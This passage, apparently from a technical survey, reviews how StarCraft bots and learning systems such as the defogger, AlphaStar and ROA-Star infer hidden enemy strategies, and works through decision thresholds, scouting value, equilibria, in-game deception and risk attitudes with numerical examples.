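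Synnaeve and colleagues trained the network on about 59,000 human games from STARDATA. Replays provide both the fogged view, used as input, and the true state, used as the target. They compared the network with rules of the kind bots use: leave each unit where the player last saw it, remember every unit forever, or remember every unit and add everything the tech tree implies. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. Each column shows the best rule or the best network for that task.

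| Time predicted | Building types, rules | Building types, network | Hidden units by cell, rules | Hidden units by cell, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 5 seconds ahead | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 15 seconds ahead | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 30 seconds ahead | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The tech-tree rules already predict buildings well, missing only those that nothing seen so far implies. When predicting five seconds ahead, the rules identified 83% of the building types that existed and the network identified 93%, with about the same precision. The improvement was much larger for hidden units, although more than half of the network's placements of them were wrong. The present should be no harder to predict than the future, so the differences between rows probably come from how well each network happened to train.

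They also connected the defogger to a strong rule-based Zerg bot, which played 1,820 games per setting against Terran and Protoss bots. The bot normally won 61% of its games. The table shows its win rate when one or both of two modules used the defogger's estimates.

| Source of the enemy's unit counts | Army movement only | Production only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defogger, now | 57% | 62% | 59% |
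| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 61% | 66% | 61% |
| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 50% | 59% | 49% |
| True counts | 57% | 66% | 72% |

The defogger's estimates helped production as much as the true counts did. A five-point gain over this many games is unlikely to be luck, though it is also the best result of nine settings. The estimates never helped army movement. Synnaeve and colleagues explain that production errors even out over time, whereas an army that attacks on a low estimate and retreats on a high one loses units in both cases. Even the true counts lowered the win rate when only the army used them, probably because the programmers had tuned the rules for normal visibility.

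For rare threats, the cell counts leave out information a defender would want. An output of 0.4 Dark Templar could mean a 40% chance of one or a 10% chance of four.

### How AlphaStar dealt with hidden information

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) uses one neural network to play all of StarCraft II, from choosing buildings to moving units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it first to imitate human players and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and training makes the choices that led to wins more likely. Four parts of the design affect how AlphaStar handles the fog of war.

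At each step, AlphaStar's network receives the units it can currently see and snapshots of enemy buildings, much as a human would. This input leaves out enemy units that have gone back into the fog. A large LSTM carries information forward from the start of the game, and anything AlphaStar remembers about those units must be stored there.

During training, AlphaStar has a second output that uses both players' views to estimate how likely the agent is to win, and the training program judges each decision by whether the result was better or worse than that estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes a second base while hidden Dark Templar are on their way, and loses. An estimate based only on the agent's view might have been 60%, so the loss would count heavily against the second base. An estimate that includes the opponent's view might have been 15%, so the same loss would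 count for much less. Over many games the agent should learn much the same thing from either estimate, but using both views leaves far less noise to average out. In a simplified test, agents trained with the opponent's view won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. The network that chooses the actions never receives the hidden information, and AlphaStar doesn't need the value estimate in real games.

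Vinyals and colleagues extracted a statistic, called z, from each of 971,000 human replays. It consisted of the player's first 20 buildings and units and a record of what they produced over the game. In many training games, the agent received a z and a reward for following it. Without this, an agent that had learned to win with ground units would rarely discover a working air strategy, because its clumsy first attempts would lose. In their tests, agents trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that used all of it.

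An agent that plays only against itself can cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar's main agents therefore trained in a league, where they also played saved copies of earlier agents and more often met those that beat them. The chance of drawing an opponent is proportional to (1 − w) raised to some power, where w is the agent's win rate against it. In an invented example, if the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games and the power is 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. The agent therefore practises often against a strategy that beats it, even a rare one. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find such strategies, some by playing only the main agents and others by playing the whole league. Adding both kinds raised the main agents' rating in tests from 1,540 to 1,824.

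Training against a varied league helps an agent deal with the fog indirectly, by pushing it towards builds that do tolerably against all the strategies it might face. A player can choose such a build without knowing which strategy is coming.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three factions and ranked above 99.8% of active players on Blizzard's online service. A version trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. Its opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated games.

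### Whether AlphaStar scouted or held beliefs

Ratings cannot settle this, because a player can win with a safe build and excellent unit control. The best evidence comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent, who built a successor to AlphaStar, called ROA-Star, in 2023. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, they reviewed AlphaStar's published games and concluded that it rarely scouted effectively. They cite games it lost easily to cannon rushes, even though DeepMind had included a cannon rush among the strategies it used to check the league's robustness.

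They also played their own reimplementation of AlphaStar against four opponents with different fixed strategies, 150 games each, and plotted the contents of its LSTM memory in two dimensions. The points for the four opponents overlapped throughout. In the same plot for ROA-Star's opponent model, the points overlapped at three minutes but had separated by minute six.

This casts doubt on whether AlphaStar kept a clear picture of its opponent's strategy, but doesn't prove that it didn't. The group trained its copy with much less computing power than DeepMind used, and a two-dimensional plot of a large memory can hide information that the network still uses. A better test would be to train a small classifier to predict, from the memory alone, whether the opponent has a hidden building. If the classifier succeeded, the memory would contain that information, though the agent might not act on it.

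### ROA-Star's opponent model

ROA-Star restores inference about the opponent as a separate component. An encoder receives only what the agent can observe of the opponent and compresses it into a short list of numbers. A decoder predicts hidden facts from that list: how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies are in progress, and whether key buildings stand outside the opponent's base. Huang and colleagues trained both on 120,938 human replays of Protoss against Protoss and then froze them. During league training, the agent received the encoder's list as an extra input.

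The training program also rewards the agent for useful scouting. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns a reward for any drop in the decoder's prediction error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gave to the truth. Suppose the opponent has a Dark Shrine, the StarCraft II building that unlocks Dark Templar, and the decoder gives it a probability of 20%. The error is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If a scout finds the building and the probability rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.11 and the agent earns 1.50. If there is no Dark Shrine and a search lowers the probability from 20% to 5%, the agent earns 0.17. The agent can therefore earn a reward for a search that finds nothing, which is the kind of evidence the build-tree model ignored.

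Huang and colleagues tested the model's predictions separately from its game results, using 3,000 human replays under fog. Average precision was 0.73 for technologies in progress and 0.75 for buildings hidden outside the base, where 1 means that the model ranks every true case above every false one. Both are good scores for events this rare.

Agents trained with the opponent model found new enemy buildings sooner and adapted their own tech to the opponent. For example, against Dark Templar they built more Photon Cannons and Forges, the buildings that unlock the cannons. They beat an opponent that specialized in Stalkers (walkers that learn to teleport) in 52% of games, compared with 22% for agents trained without the model. Against three other specialists, their win rates were six to ten percentage points higher.

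The finished agent played 20 games against each of three leading professionals, who could study the replays between games. It won 10, 12 and 10 of these games. Its win rate was high at first and fell as the professionals learned how it played, but none of them found a strategy that kept beating it. All the training and matches were Protoss against Protoss on one map.

Petran and Edelkamp (2026) give a reason for caution about such comparisons in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* In their small games, two agents that see only their surroundings race to collect food on a grid, and one has a network that predicts where its opponent is heading. The researchers trained this agent with the predictions, then blanked them out during play. On a map crowded with food, the agent kept its advantage, so the benefit had come from steadier training. On a sparser map, it relied on the predictions, and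 more so in thicker fog. ROA-Star's gains could likewise come from steadier training, from using the predictions during play, or from both, since Huang and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the model. The change in the agents' buildings suggests that at least part of the gain comes from inference about the opponent.

### Language models and learned simulators

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models play StarCraft II. A program turns the state of the game into text, the model outputs orders such as training a worker, and other code carries them out. The model usually has no time limit. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, the game pauses while the model generates its orders.

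*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulator called StarWM, a small language model trained on about 50,000 short extracts from games. It predicts what the player will observe five seconds after a given order. The playing model proposes an order, receives the prediction and can then revise the order. Against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, a 32-billion-parameter model won 20% of 20 games without the simulator and 50% of 20 games with it.

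Little of the gain came from working out the enemy's plans. StarWM predicted the player's own side very well, scoring 3.46 on a measure of how far predicted units were from their true places, where lower is better. Copying the current observation scored 8.37. For visible enemy units, StarWM did worse than copying, scoring 18.09 against 16.13. Zhang and colleagues trained another version on three successive observations, which helped a little, and conclude that the method needs a longer memory and an explicit model of beliefs. The defogger had the longer memory in 2018, but it could not predict the effects of the player's own orders.

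These win rates understate what language models can do in 2026, because the models tested were far smaller than the strongest available. They also don't come from real-time play, since an average decision took 11.6 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model and the simulator.

Other recent work gives language models more of the information they need to infer an opponent's strategy, but does not yet measure how well they infer it. The agent in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) retrieves summaries of past games, much as the Case-Based Tactician did in Wargus. *RTSGameBench* (2026) includes a task labelled opponent modelling, in which a model must scout a fortified base in the fog and build an army that can break it. It scores runs by whether the target falls in time, so a model can pass by building a huge army. *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy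 game played entirely in text, stores old sightings with their times and lets models keep notes between turns. Researchers could test inference directly by comparing these notes with the true state of the game.

In the full game, AlphaStar and ROA-Star remain the strongest of these systems. Both use a learned memory of their observations to choose actions, and ROA-Star also explicitly predicts what it has not observed. Neither system applies Bayes' rule to a list of strategies.

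### Compared with the Bayesian models

| System | Recorded games | What a person can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Build-tree model (2011) | about 1,000 per match-up and faction | a probability for every build tree |
| Hostetler and colleagues (2012) | 509 | probable unit counts and strategy states |
| Defogger (2018) | about 59,000 | estimated units in each part of the map |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 971,000 | nothing directly about the opponent |
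| ROA-Star's opponent model (2023) | 120,938 for one match-up | probabilities for units, research and hidden buildings |

The Bayesian models need far less data than neural networks because their programmers supply the structure, which is a particular advantage against one known opponent. In *Player Imitation for Build Actions in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, Partlan, Madkour and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate individual Zerg players. For one player, a network trained on 50 of that player's own games predicted builds no better than one trained on hundreds of another player's games. A Bayesian program, by contrast, can shift its prior after a single game.

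The gap in computing requirements is wider still. The build-tree model learned its curves in a tenth of a second on one processor. ROA-Star trained for 50 days, with 64 graphics processors and 4,600 processor cores for each of its four agents. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that copying AlphaStar's league with fewer machines would have taken more than ten days for a single round of exploiter training. Much of this computation goes into learning to play the whole game, though, and ROA-Star's opponent model alone took half a day to train.

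The networks learn relationships that the Bayesian modellers had to leave out. The particle filter could not represent time or spending, and the build-tree model left out the player's own side. The defogger takes in all three at least indirectly, through its memory and the units on both sides, without anyone having to write equations for them. It is unclear how much this improves the inference, because Synnaeve and colleagues compared the defogger with rules but did not test a Bayesian model on the same sightings.

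When an opponent uses an unfamiliar strategy, a Bayesian model with a fixed list of strategies may have no entry that matches, which at least shows the programmer that something is wrong. A neural network returns an answer for any input, with no sign that the situation is new. AlphaStar's league training was meant to leave few strategies unfamiliar, but human players still beat it with cannon rushes.

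A programmer can add a missing build tree to a Bayesian model from one replay and give it a wide probability curve, while a network needs more training. When Blizzard changed the set of competitive maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test, DeepMind did not retrain its agents but had them play only on the four maps common to both sets.

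## Choosing a response when the guess may be wrong

A Bayesian model or a neural network can estimate how likely each enemy plan is, but the player still has to decide what to build. Preparing only for the most probable plan is a mistake when a less likely threat, such as Dark Templar, takes few resources to prepare for and would be ruinous to miss.

### When detection pays

Suppose a Terran player must decide whether to build early detection (an Engineering Bay and some turrets) against a Protoss opponent. The invented numbers below are the Terran player's chances of winning.

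| | Opponent goes for Dark Templar | Opponent does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| No early detection | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Against Dark Templar, detection adds 45 percentage points. Against anything else it costs 6, because the same minerals would have bought workers or tanks. If p is the probability of Dark Templar, detection is the better choice when

0.45 × p > 0.06 × (1 − p)

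which means p > 0.06 / 0.51, or about 12%. The threshold is the cost of preparing for nothing, divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of being prepared. It is 50% only when the two are equal.

A program that prepares for the more likely of the two cases waits to build detection until the probability of Dark Templar reaches 50%. In the earlier example with three openings, a player who has seen only a cybernetics core at 240 seconds should put early expansion at 47%, Dark Templar at 28% and robotics at 25%. A program that responds to the most likely opening would skip detection and win 42% of such games, compared with 51% if it built detection.

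The numbers in the table could be badly wrong without changing this conclusion much. If a player without detection won 30% of games against Dark Templar instead of 15%, and unnecessary detection lowered the win rate by 12 percentage points instead of 6, the threshold would rise to 0.12 / 0.42, or 29%.

### Win rates from replays

A programmer can get real numbers for such a table by counting how often each opening beat each other opening in recorded games. Synnaeve and Bessière did this with their labelled replays and found, for example, that a Dark Templar opening won 75% of its games against one Zerg opening. This is surprising because Zerg players' Overlords detect invisible units, such as Dark Templar, from the start. One possible reason is that Protoss players often build Corsairs, fast aircraft that shoot down Overlords, before the Dark Templar arrive.

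Such figures rest on fewer games than the size of the collection suggests. If each faction has six openings, a match-up has 36 pairs, so 1,000 games give an average of 28 per pair. If 1% of players use one opening and 10% of their opponents use another, the two would meet in about one of those 1,000 games. If the 75% came from 15 wins in 20 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. With 150 wins in 200 games, the range would be 69% to 80%.

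Players also react during the game, and collecting more games would not correct for this. Suppose that in 60 of 100 games against Dark Templar, the Terran player sees the attack coming, builds detection and wins 60% of the time. In the other 40, the player has no detection and wins 15% of the time. The Terran win rate across the replays is then 42%, which mixes the two cases and matches neither entry in the table. To recover the two entries, a programmer would have to sort the games by what the Terran player built. Even then, the win rates may differ partly because the players who built detection were better.

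Results from expert games may be a poor guide to choosing a bot's response, because the bot may handle an expert's opening badly, as UAlbertaBot did. Results from the bot's own games would be a better source if it has played enough of them.

### What a scout is worth

Suppose the player has not scouted and puts the probability of Dark Templar at 18%. The player would win 0.18 × 0.60 + 0.82 × 0.47 = 0.493 of the games with detection and 0.462 without it, so the player should build it. A player who knew the opponent's plan before deciding would win 0.18 × 0.60 + 0.82 × 0.53 = 0.543. Scouting can therefore raise the win rate by at most about 0.05, and all of that gain comes from games in which the player learns that the turrets are unnecessary.

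The limit is lower for a player who is already fairly sure. Perfect information is worth 0.45 × p below the threshold and 0.06 × (1 − p) above it. Both formulas reach their maximum of 5.3 points at the threshold. At a probability of 5%, perfect information is worth 2.3 points.

Real scouts sometimes miss things. With the likelihoods from the first Bayes example, a scout at four minutes sees a citadel in 90% of Dark Templar games and 5% of the others. Seeing one raises the probability of Dark Templar to 80%, while not seeing one lowers it to 2%, and the player can then skip detection. Following the scout's report wins 53.2% of games, so this scout adds almost 4 percentage points to the win rate.

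Suppose the scout finds the citadel in only 30% of Dark Templar games. When it sees nothing, the probability falls from 18% to 14%, which is still above the threshold. The player should build turrets whatever the scout reports, so scouting does not help with this decision. With these numbers, the scout has to find the citadel in at least 42% of Dark Templar games before an empty report justifies going without detection. In the games that Hostetler and colleagues studied, Terran players had found an existing robotics facility 37% of the time.

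Blizzard's *General Strategy* warns that sending a worker to scout early can be damaging in a one-on-one game, because even a single worker is very important at that stage. Liquipedia advises StarCraft II players to scout if their opening is vulnerable to "cheese" (players' term for early tricks), but notes that players in the higher leagues disagree about sending a worker. Both positions can be right, depending on the opening. A player whose opening already copes with the likely tricks would do the same thing whatever the scout found.

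### Acting in time

Detection helps only if it is ready when the attack arrives. Suppose the Engineering Bay and the first turret together take 70 seconds to build (an invented figure), and the first Dark Templar arrives at 5:10. The player then has to start building by 4:00. Waiting until 4:00 does no harm and may bring another sighting, but waiting longer makes the detection late. A program that waits for proof, such as a finished Templar Archives, gets about a minute's warning, so its turret is about ten seconds late. The player therefore has to act on weak evidence, which a low threshold allows.

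This is why Steamhammer starts some of its reactions on a prediction alone. But in the version that *the opponent model in Steamhammer 1.4* describes, the bot chose its opening at the start of the game and could not change it, so later scouting could not correct an opening chosen on a wrong first prediction.

A player can sometimes buy the slow part of a response first. Suppose building an Engineering Bay without turrets lowers the chance of winning by 2 percentage points when it proves unnecessary, and a second look will show whether turrets are needed while there is still time to add them. At a prior of 18%, this player wins 0.18 × 0.60 + 0.82 × 0.51 = 0.526 of games. That is two thirds of the way from the best choice without scouting (0.493) to perfect information (0.543).

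Amos-Binks and Weber (2023), in *Risk Management*, tested whether bots prepare before they see a threat or only afterwards. (This is Bryan Weber, not the Weber who wrote EISBot.) They used 11,695 replays from the 2020 AIIDE competition, in which each pair of the 13 bots played about 150 games, and recorded every 30 seconds how much each bot had invested in detectors and in anti-air units. They then compared games in which the opponent showed an invisible or flying unit with games in which it did not, controlling for the bot, the time and the size of its economy.

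On average, bots invested more in detectors after seeing an invisible unit. McRave's author, whose bot was an entrant, told Amos-Binks and Weber that programmers would call this "panic buying". The effect was 4.13 on a logarithmic scale, which Amos-Binks and Weber read as a 413% increase, but a logarithmic difference that large doesn't convert to a percentage that way. A bot that went from no detectors to one 75-mineral turret would rise by 4.33 on the same scale, so a typical reaction may have been about one turret.

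They also found more investment than expected in the 30 seconds before the first sighting, which they call anticipation. The bots may have seen a building that unlocks invisible units, or remembered earlier games against the same opponent. This result is less certain because a second statistical method could not estimate the effect. Most bots' build orders are so regular that each threat tends to appear at the same time in every game, which leaves little to compare. Some bots had gaps in their reactions. McRave, for example, hardly reacted to aircraft until very late in the game, and its author confirmed that the 2020 version did not build anti-air defences early.

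Acting early on weak evidence can also waste resources, because the evidence keeps changing. If the probability of Dark Templar rises from 11% to 14% and then falls to 10%, a program that applies the 12% threshold at every step will order an Engineering Bay, cancel it and perhaps order it again. The scripted Terran bot in the earlier example spent resources on two opposite plans in this way.

The remedy is to include the loss from switching in the calculation. The advantage of detection over no detection is 0.51 × p − 0.06. If each change of plan loses 2 points, the player should switch to detection only when that advantage exceeds 0.02, which happens when p is above about 16%, and give it up only when the advantage falls below −0.02, which happens when p is below about 8%. Between these thresholds, the player should keep the current plan. Once the turrets are built, the resources spent on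 them can't be recovered, so there is little to gain by switching back.

### When the opponent chooses too

The calculations so far assume a fixed probability of Dark Templar, but the opponent may know what the Terran player tends to do and choose accordingly. If the Terran player always builds detection, the opponent should never go for Dark Templar, and the Terran player wins 47% of games. That falls to 15% if the Terran player never builds detection, because the opponent should then always go for Dark Templar.

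The Terran player can do better by being unpredictable. If they build detection with probability q, they win 0.15 + 0.45 × q of the games against Dark Templar and 0.53 − 0.06 × q of the others. These win rates are equal at q = 0.38 / 0.51, or about 75%, where the Terran player wins 48.5% of games whatever the opponent does. The opponent's matching strategy is to go for Dark Templar about 12% of the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

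The opponent's 12% rate equals the decision threshold, so the Terran player does equally well with or without detection. Knowing the opponent's habits therefore does not help the player choose.

Scouting changes the equilibrium as well. If the Terran player gets the good scout from above for free and the opponent knows about it, the Terran player's best strategy is to follow the scout's report about 93% of the time and skip detection the rest of the time. This wins 52.7% of games, 4 points more than before, and the opponent should now go for Dark Templar less than 1% of the time. The scout is worth nearly as much as it was against an opponent who used that opening 18% of the time, even though it almost never finds one and would seem useless if judged only by what it discovered.

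### Exploiting a habit or staying safe

Real opponents do not play the equilibrium, and a player who knows their habits can win more. If an opponent has gone for Dark Templar in 5% of past games, the best response is never to build detection, which wins with probability 0.511. The equilibrium strategy would win with probability 0.485, so exploiting the habit gains 2.6 percentage points. But if the opponent has noticed and now goes for Dark Templar every time, the player wins with probability only 0.15, which is 33.5 points worse than the equilibrium strategy. Exploiting the habit is better only if the chance of such a change is below about 7%.

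The risk is much smaller in the other direction. Against an opponent who goes for Dark Templar 30% of the time, the best response is to build detection every time. This gains 2.4 points over the equilibrium, and if the opponent stops going for Dark Templar, the player loses only 1.5 points.

Researchers call a method *safe* if it tries to exploit an opponent without ever falling below what the equilibrium guarantees. Over a series of games, a player can do this by risking only what the opponent's earlier mistakes have given away. The player has to know the equilibrium first, and according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023), the available methods for computing one do not scale to large games with hidden information, such as no-limit Texas hold 'em poker. For players with only an approximate equilibrium, the paper relaxes the guarantee and measures safety against the worst result their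 own strategy could suffer.

In StarCraft, researchers have made the game small by choosing only among complete strategies. Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2016), in *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, used bots from the 2015 AIIDE competition as the strategies and treated the choice between them as a game in itself. In the fullest version of the experiment, the group first had eight Protoss bots play one another on one map with their learning switched off. They removed two bots that beat nearly everything and one that lost to everything. Three of the remaining five formed a cycle:

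| Winner | Loser | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | CruzBot | 84% |
| CruzBot | Xelnaga, which always goes for Dark Templar | 74% |
| Xelnaga | Skynet | 73% |

In the equilibrium, a player picks Xelnaga 42% of the time, Skynet 30% and CruzBot 28%, and never uses the other two. When three strategies beat each other in a cycle, each one's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Skynet beats CruzBot by 68 points, and the other two margins are 48 and 46, so Xelnaga's share is 68 / (68 + 48 + 46), or 42%.

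The group then compared methods of picking a bot by running each method through thousands of simulated matches, with results drawn from the recorded games. The table shows each method's win rate against different kinds of opponent.

| How the player picks | Against opponents with a fixed habit | Against opponents slow to change | Against opponents using game theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 49% | 50% |
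| Equilibrium, but countering the opponent's commonest choice 40% of the time | 65% | 51% | 50% |
| Always countering the opponent's last choice | 87% | 65% | 49% |

Exploitation worked well against weak opponents and did almost no harm against strong ones. But none of these opponents tried to anticipate the counter, so the experiment provides little evidence about the danger of being exploited in return.

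The results reversed when the group let the bots learn between matches. The method that always countered the last choice relied on the original table of results, and its overall win rate fell from 62% to 24%. Against a player who always picked Skynet, it kept choosing NUSBot, the best counter in the table. NUSBot won 94% of those games when the bots could not learn and 32% when they could, because Skynet had learned to beat it. The method still predicted the opponent's choice correctly, but its information about the best counter was out of date.

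Tavares (2017), in *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games*, concludes that a player should leave the equilibrium against weak opponents and return to it against strong ones. Tavares also notes that the guarantee covers only the choice among the listed strategies. An opponent can still win by doing something in the game that no listed strategy would do.

The group's competition entry, MegaBot, picked one of three older bots before each game and learned from the results, much as the bots described earlier choose openings by past win rates. Tavares (2017) reports in *Algorithm Selection in Zero-Sum Computer Games* that MegaBot finished seventh of 16 at one 2016 competition and ninth of 22 at another, ahead of all three of those older bots. It did no better because none of the three could beat the strongest entrants.

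### Deception

An opponent who knows that the player scouts can try to control what the scout sees, for example by hiding a building. Suppose the opponent puts the citadel in an unusual place, so that the scout finds it in 40% of Dark Templar games instead of 90%. A program that learned the 90% figure from ordinary replays still skips detection whenever the scout doesn't find the citadel. It now wins 49.15% of its games, slightly less than the 49.3% it would win by always building detection and never scouting. If the opponent also goes for Dark Templar more often, say in 40% of games, the program wins 45%, against 52% for one that always builds detection.

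The opposite trick is to show a building and then cancel it. StarCraft refunds three quarters of the price, so an opponent who starts a citadel, lets the scout see it and cancels it loses about 38 minerals and 25 gas. If 30% of the opponents who are not going for Dark Templar do this, the probability of Dark Templar after a sighted citadel drops from 80% to 40%. That is still far above the player's low threshold, so the player builds turrets and loses 6 points whenever the citadel is a fake. If the scout survives, the player can expose the trick by keeping it in the base long enough to see whether the citadel is finished.

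A player who knows how often opponents hide and fake buildings can adjust the likelihoods. Deception then makes scouting less informative, but apart from the resources spent on scouting, the player does no worse on average than one who faces the same mix of plans without scouting. The larger losses come from trusting likelihoods that no longer match how opponents play.

Strong human players also design openings that stay ambiguous. Liquipedia's *iloveoov Fake Mech* describes a Terran opening against Zerg named after the professional who created it. Terran players in this match-up rely on either vehicles ("mech") or infantry ("bio"), and Zerg players need very different counters to each. After Zerg players learned to counter vehicles, iloveoov devised an opening that suggested one approach but could turn into the other, so that opponents with limited information would pick the wrong counter.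 A classifier would have trouble here even if it could see the whole map, because the Terran player makes much of the decision after the buildings are up.

### Attitudes to risk

*microPhantom* (Richoux, 2020) describes a bot that makes these choices by calculation. The bot plays microRTS, a very simple RTS game that Ontañón wrote for research, in which players on a small grid build workers and three kinds of soldier. Heavy units beat light units, light beat ranged, and ranged beat heavy. The bot has to decide what to train without seeing the whole enemy army.

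It first estimates the army it can't see. For each type of soldier it computes

1 + 2 × (number in view now) + (number seen earlier and not known to be dead)

and divides by the total for all three types. If it sees three light units now and saw one heavy unit earlier, the scores are 7 for light, 2 for heavy and 1 for ranged, which gives probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Units in view count double so that the bot notices quickly when the opponent changes plan, and the 1 keeps any type from dropping to zero. The bot then estimates how much the enemy's workers have gathered, subtracts the cost of everything it has seen, and spends the remainder on soldiers drawn at random with these probabilities. Each repetition gives one possible enemy army. This assumes that the hidden soldiers resemble the visible ones, so an opponent who shows light units and hides heavy ones will mislead it.

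Next, the bot scores each affordable purchase against many of these possible armies. A surplus against one type of enemy unit adds at most 1 point, while a shortfall of x subtracts x² + 1 points. Being short by one loses 2 points and being short by three loses 10, so a purchase that is adequate against every type scores higher than one that is excellent against two and very weak against the third.

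Finally, the bot combines the scores with a formula from decision theory called rank-dependent utility. For a choice with only two possible outcomes, it is

value = worse outcome + φ(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If φ leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary average. If φ shrinks them, the better outcome gets less weight and the bot becomes pessimistic. If φ enlarges them, the bot becomes optimistic.

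In the Dark Templar example, a pessimist who squares every probability would build detection once the probability of Dark Templar reached about 8%, instead of 12%. Richoux's pessimistic function is S-shaped. It lowers only chances below about 69% and raises larger ones towards certainty. It counts a 90% chance of a good outcome as 99%, so a 10% chance of disaster gets a weight of only 1%. A Terran player who applied this function to the table would not build detection until the probability of Dark Templar reached 27%. In microPhantom, the heavy penalty for large shortfalls works against this effect, but the function is a poor choice for rare but disastrous threats.

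Richoux tested the method against POLightRush, a baseline bot that was the hardest opponent in the 2018 and 2019 microRTS competitions. A win scores 1 and a draw scores a half. The comparison bot is identical to Richoux's except that it picks its soldiers at random.

| Bot and maps | Random soldiers | Calculated soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, 6 maps, neutral | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Earlier version, 6 maps, optimistic | 40.0% | 44.9% |
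| Earlier version, 6 maps, pessimistic | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| microPhantom, the same 6 maps | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| microPhantom, 8 competition maps | 64.9% | 76.0% |

With 600 games in each cell of the first three rows, the differences between the attitudes could easily be due to chance. The 11-point gain in microPhantom is real, but Richoux changed the scoring, the estimate of the enemy army and the use of φ all at once, so the table doesn't show which change helped. Random choice is also a weak baseline. A bot that countered whatever unit type it had seen most might have done nearly as well against an opponent that rushes with light units.

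microPhantom changes its attitude during the game. It starts neutral, becomes optimistic when it has destroyed clearly more than it has lost, and becomes pessimistic in the opposite case. That is the reverse of the usual advice. In *Steamhammer-Stardust game*, Scott writes that the stronger bot should "play conservatively, taking no risks".

In an invented example, one side is ahead by five units, and either side can take a gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing ten. The gamble changes nothing on average, but it would turn a nearly certain win into an even chance for the side that is ahead, and a nearly certain loss into an even chance for the side that is behind. A player whose table contains chances of winning needs no attitude to risk, because the response with the highest chance is the right choice whether ahead or behind. Attitude to risk matters when a program scores something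 else, such as the strength of an army.

Caution can also rest on a wrong guess. Scott describes a game in which Steamhammer built a hatchery at the natural expansion of a strong Protoss bot, Stardust. Stardust scouted the hatchery early enough to destroy it before Steamhammer could defend it, but assumed without evidence that it was trapped and stayed in its base. It spent resources on a robotics facility to fly Zealots out, and on cannons that Scott thought unnecessary because Steamhammer, playing Zerg, had no lair and Stardust could have checked. Steamhammer, meanwhile, assumed in its opening that no attack would come. It won that game and a series of others in the same way, until Stardust's programmer updated the bot to destroy the hatchery.

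### Safe default builds

Most scripts avoid the calculation by using a build order that is tolerable against everything, such as one that always includes a turret by five minutes. In the table, always building detection guarantees 0.47, only 1.5 points less than the equilibrium, and it is the best choice without scouting when the prior is 18%. Writing this rule into the script amounts to assuming that the probability of Dark Templar is always above 12%.

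Human professionals do something similar. In *On Preparation and Build Orders*, the StarCraft II player qxc writes that a player can lose before seeing anything, just because of how the two openings match up, and recommends openings that avoid such losses or an extra worker scout as a hedge. A player who falls behind this way can still recover by scouting. In one of qxc's examples, a Terran player who expands greedily and then learns that an early attack is coming needs only a tank or two and some bunkers.

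If Scott has not listed a counter to the predicted plan, Steamhammer falls back on its usual random choice of openings. When he has listed counters, the bot often chooses among them at random too. Against a Terran opponent who is likely to expand behind defences, the Zerg version has five openings to draw from, with standard weights from 1 to 50 out of 100. An opponent who reads the file learns the odds but still can't be sure which opening comes next. Scott writes more generally in *StarCraft bots* that players should often make some choices at random.

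A bot that opens safely can still be weak. According to *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned*, AIUR used its defensive mood, which tries to be safe against rushes, more than any other mood on maps of every size. It won 31% of its 2,606 recorded games. The bot had not changed since 2014, while its rivals had improved.

A safe build also lowers the win rate when the threat it guards against never comes. In the table, a script that always builds detection against an opponent who never goes for Dark Templar loses 6 points, or about six wins in every 100 games, and this loss continues however many games it plays.

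## Testing whether the inference helps

The easiest test of an inference program uses replays that the program did not learn from. A researcher gives it the first few minutes of a game and compares its prediction of the opponent's strategy with what the opponent went on to do. A good score shows that the early game contains enough information to make the prediction, but not that a bot's scout would have found that information or that the bot would win more games by having it.

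### Predicting held-out replays

The researcher has to hold out whole games for testing, because snapshots of the same game are nearly identical. Holding out whole players is better still, since a program that has learned a player's habits can seem to recognise a strategy. Popular strategies also change over time, so testing on games played after the training games comes closest to real use.

The score should also be based on the guess at the moment when the player has to act. In the earlier example, the Terran player had to start building detection by 4:00. A score averaged over the whole game includes many late guesses, which are easy because the deciding buildings already exist.

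Accuracy is a poor way to compare methods when one strategy dominates, because a method can score well by always predicting that strategy, without recognising what the opponent is doing. In the Zerg mirror games that Weber and Mateas collected, over 70% of players used the same opening, which gets Mutalisks (fast flyers) from two hatcheries, and even the crude state lattice did as well as the learning algorithms.

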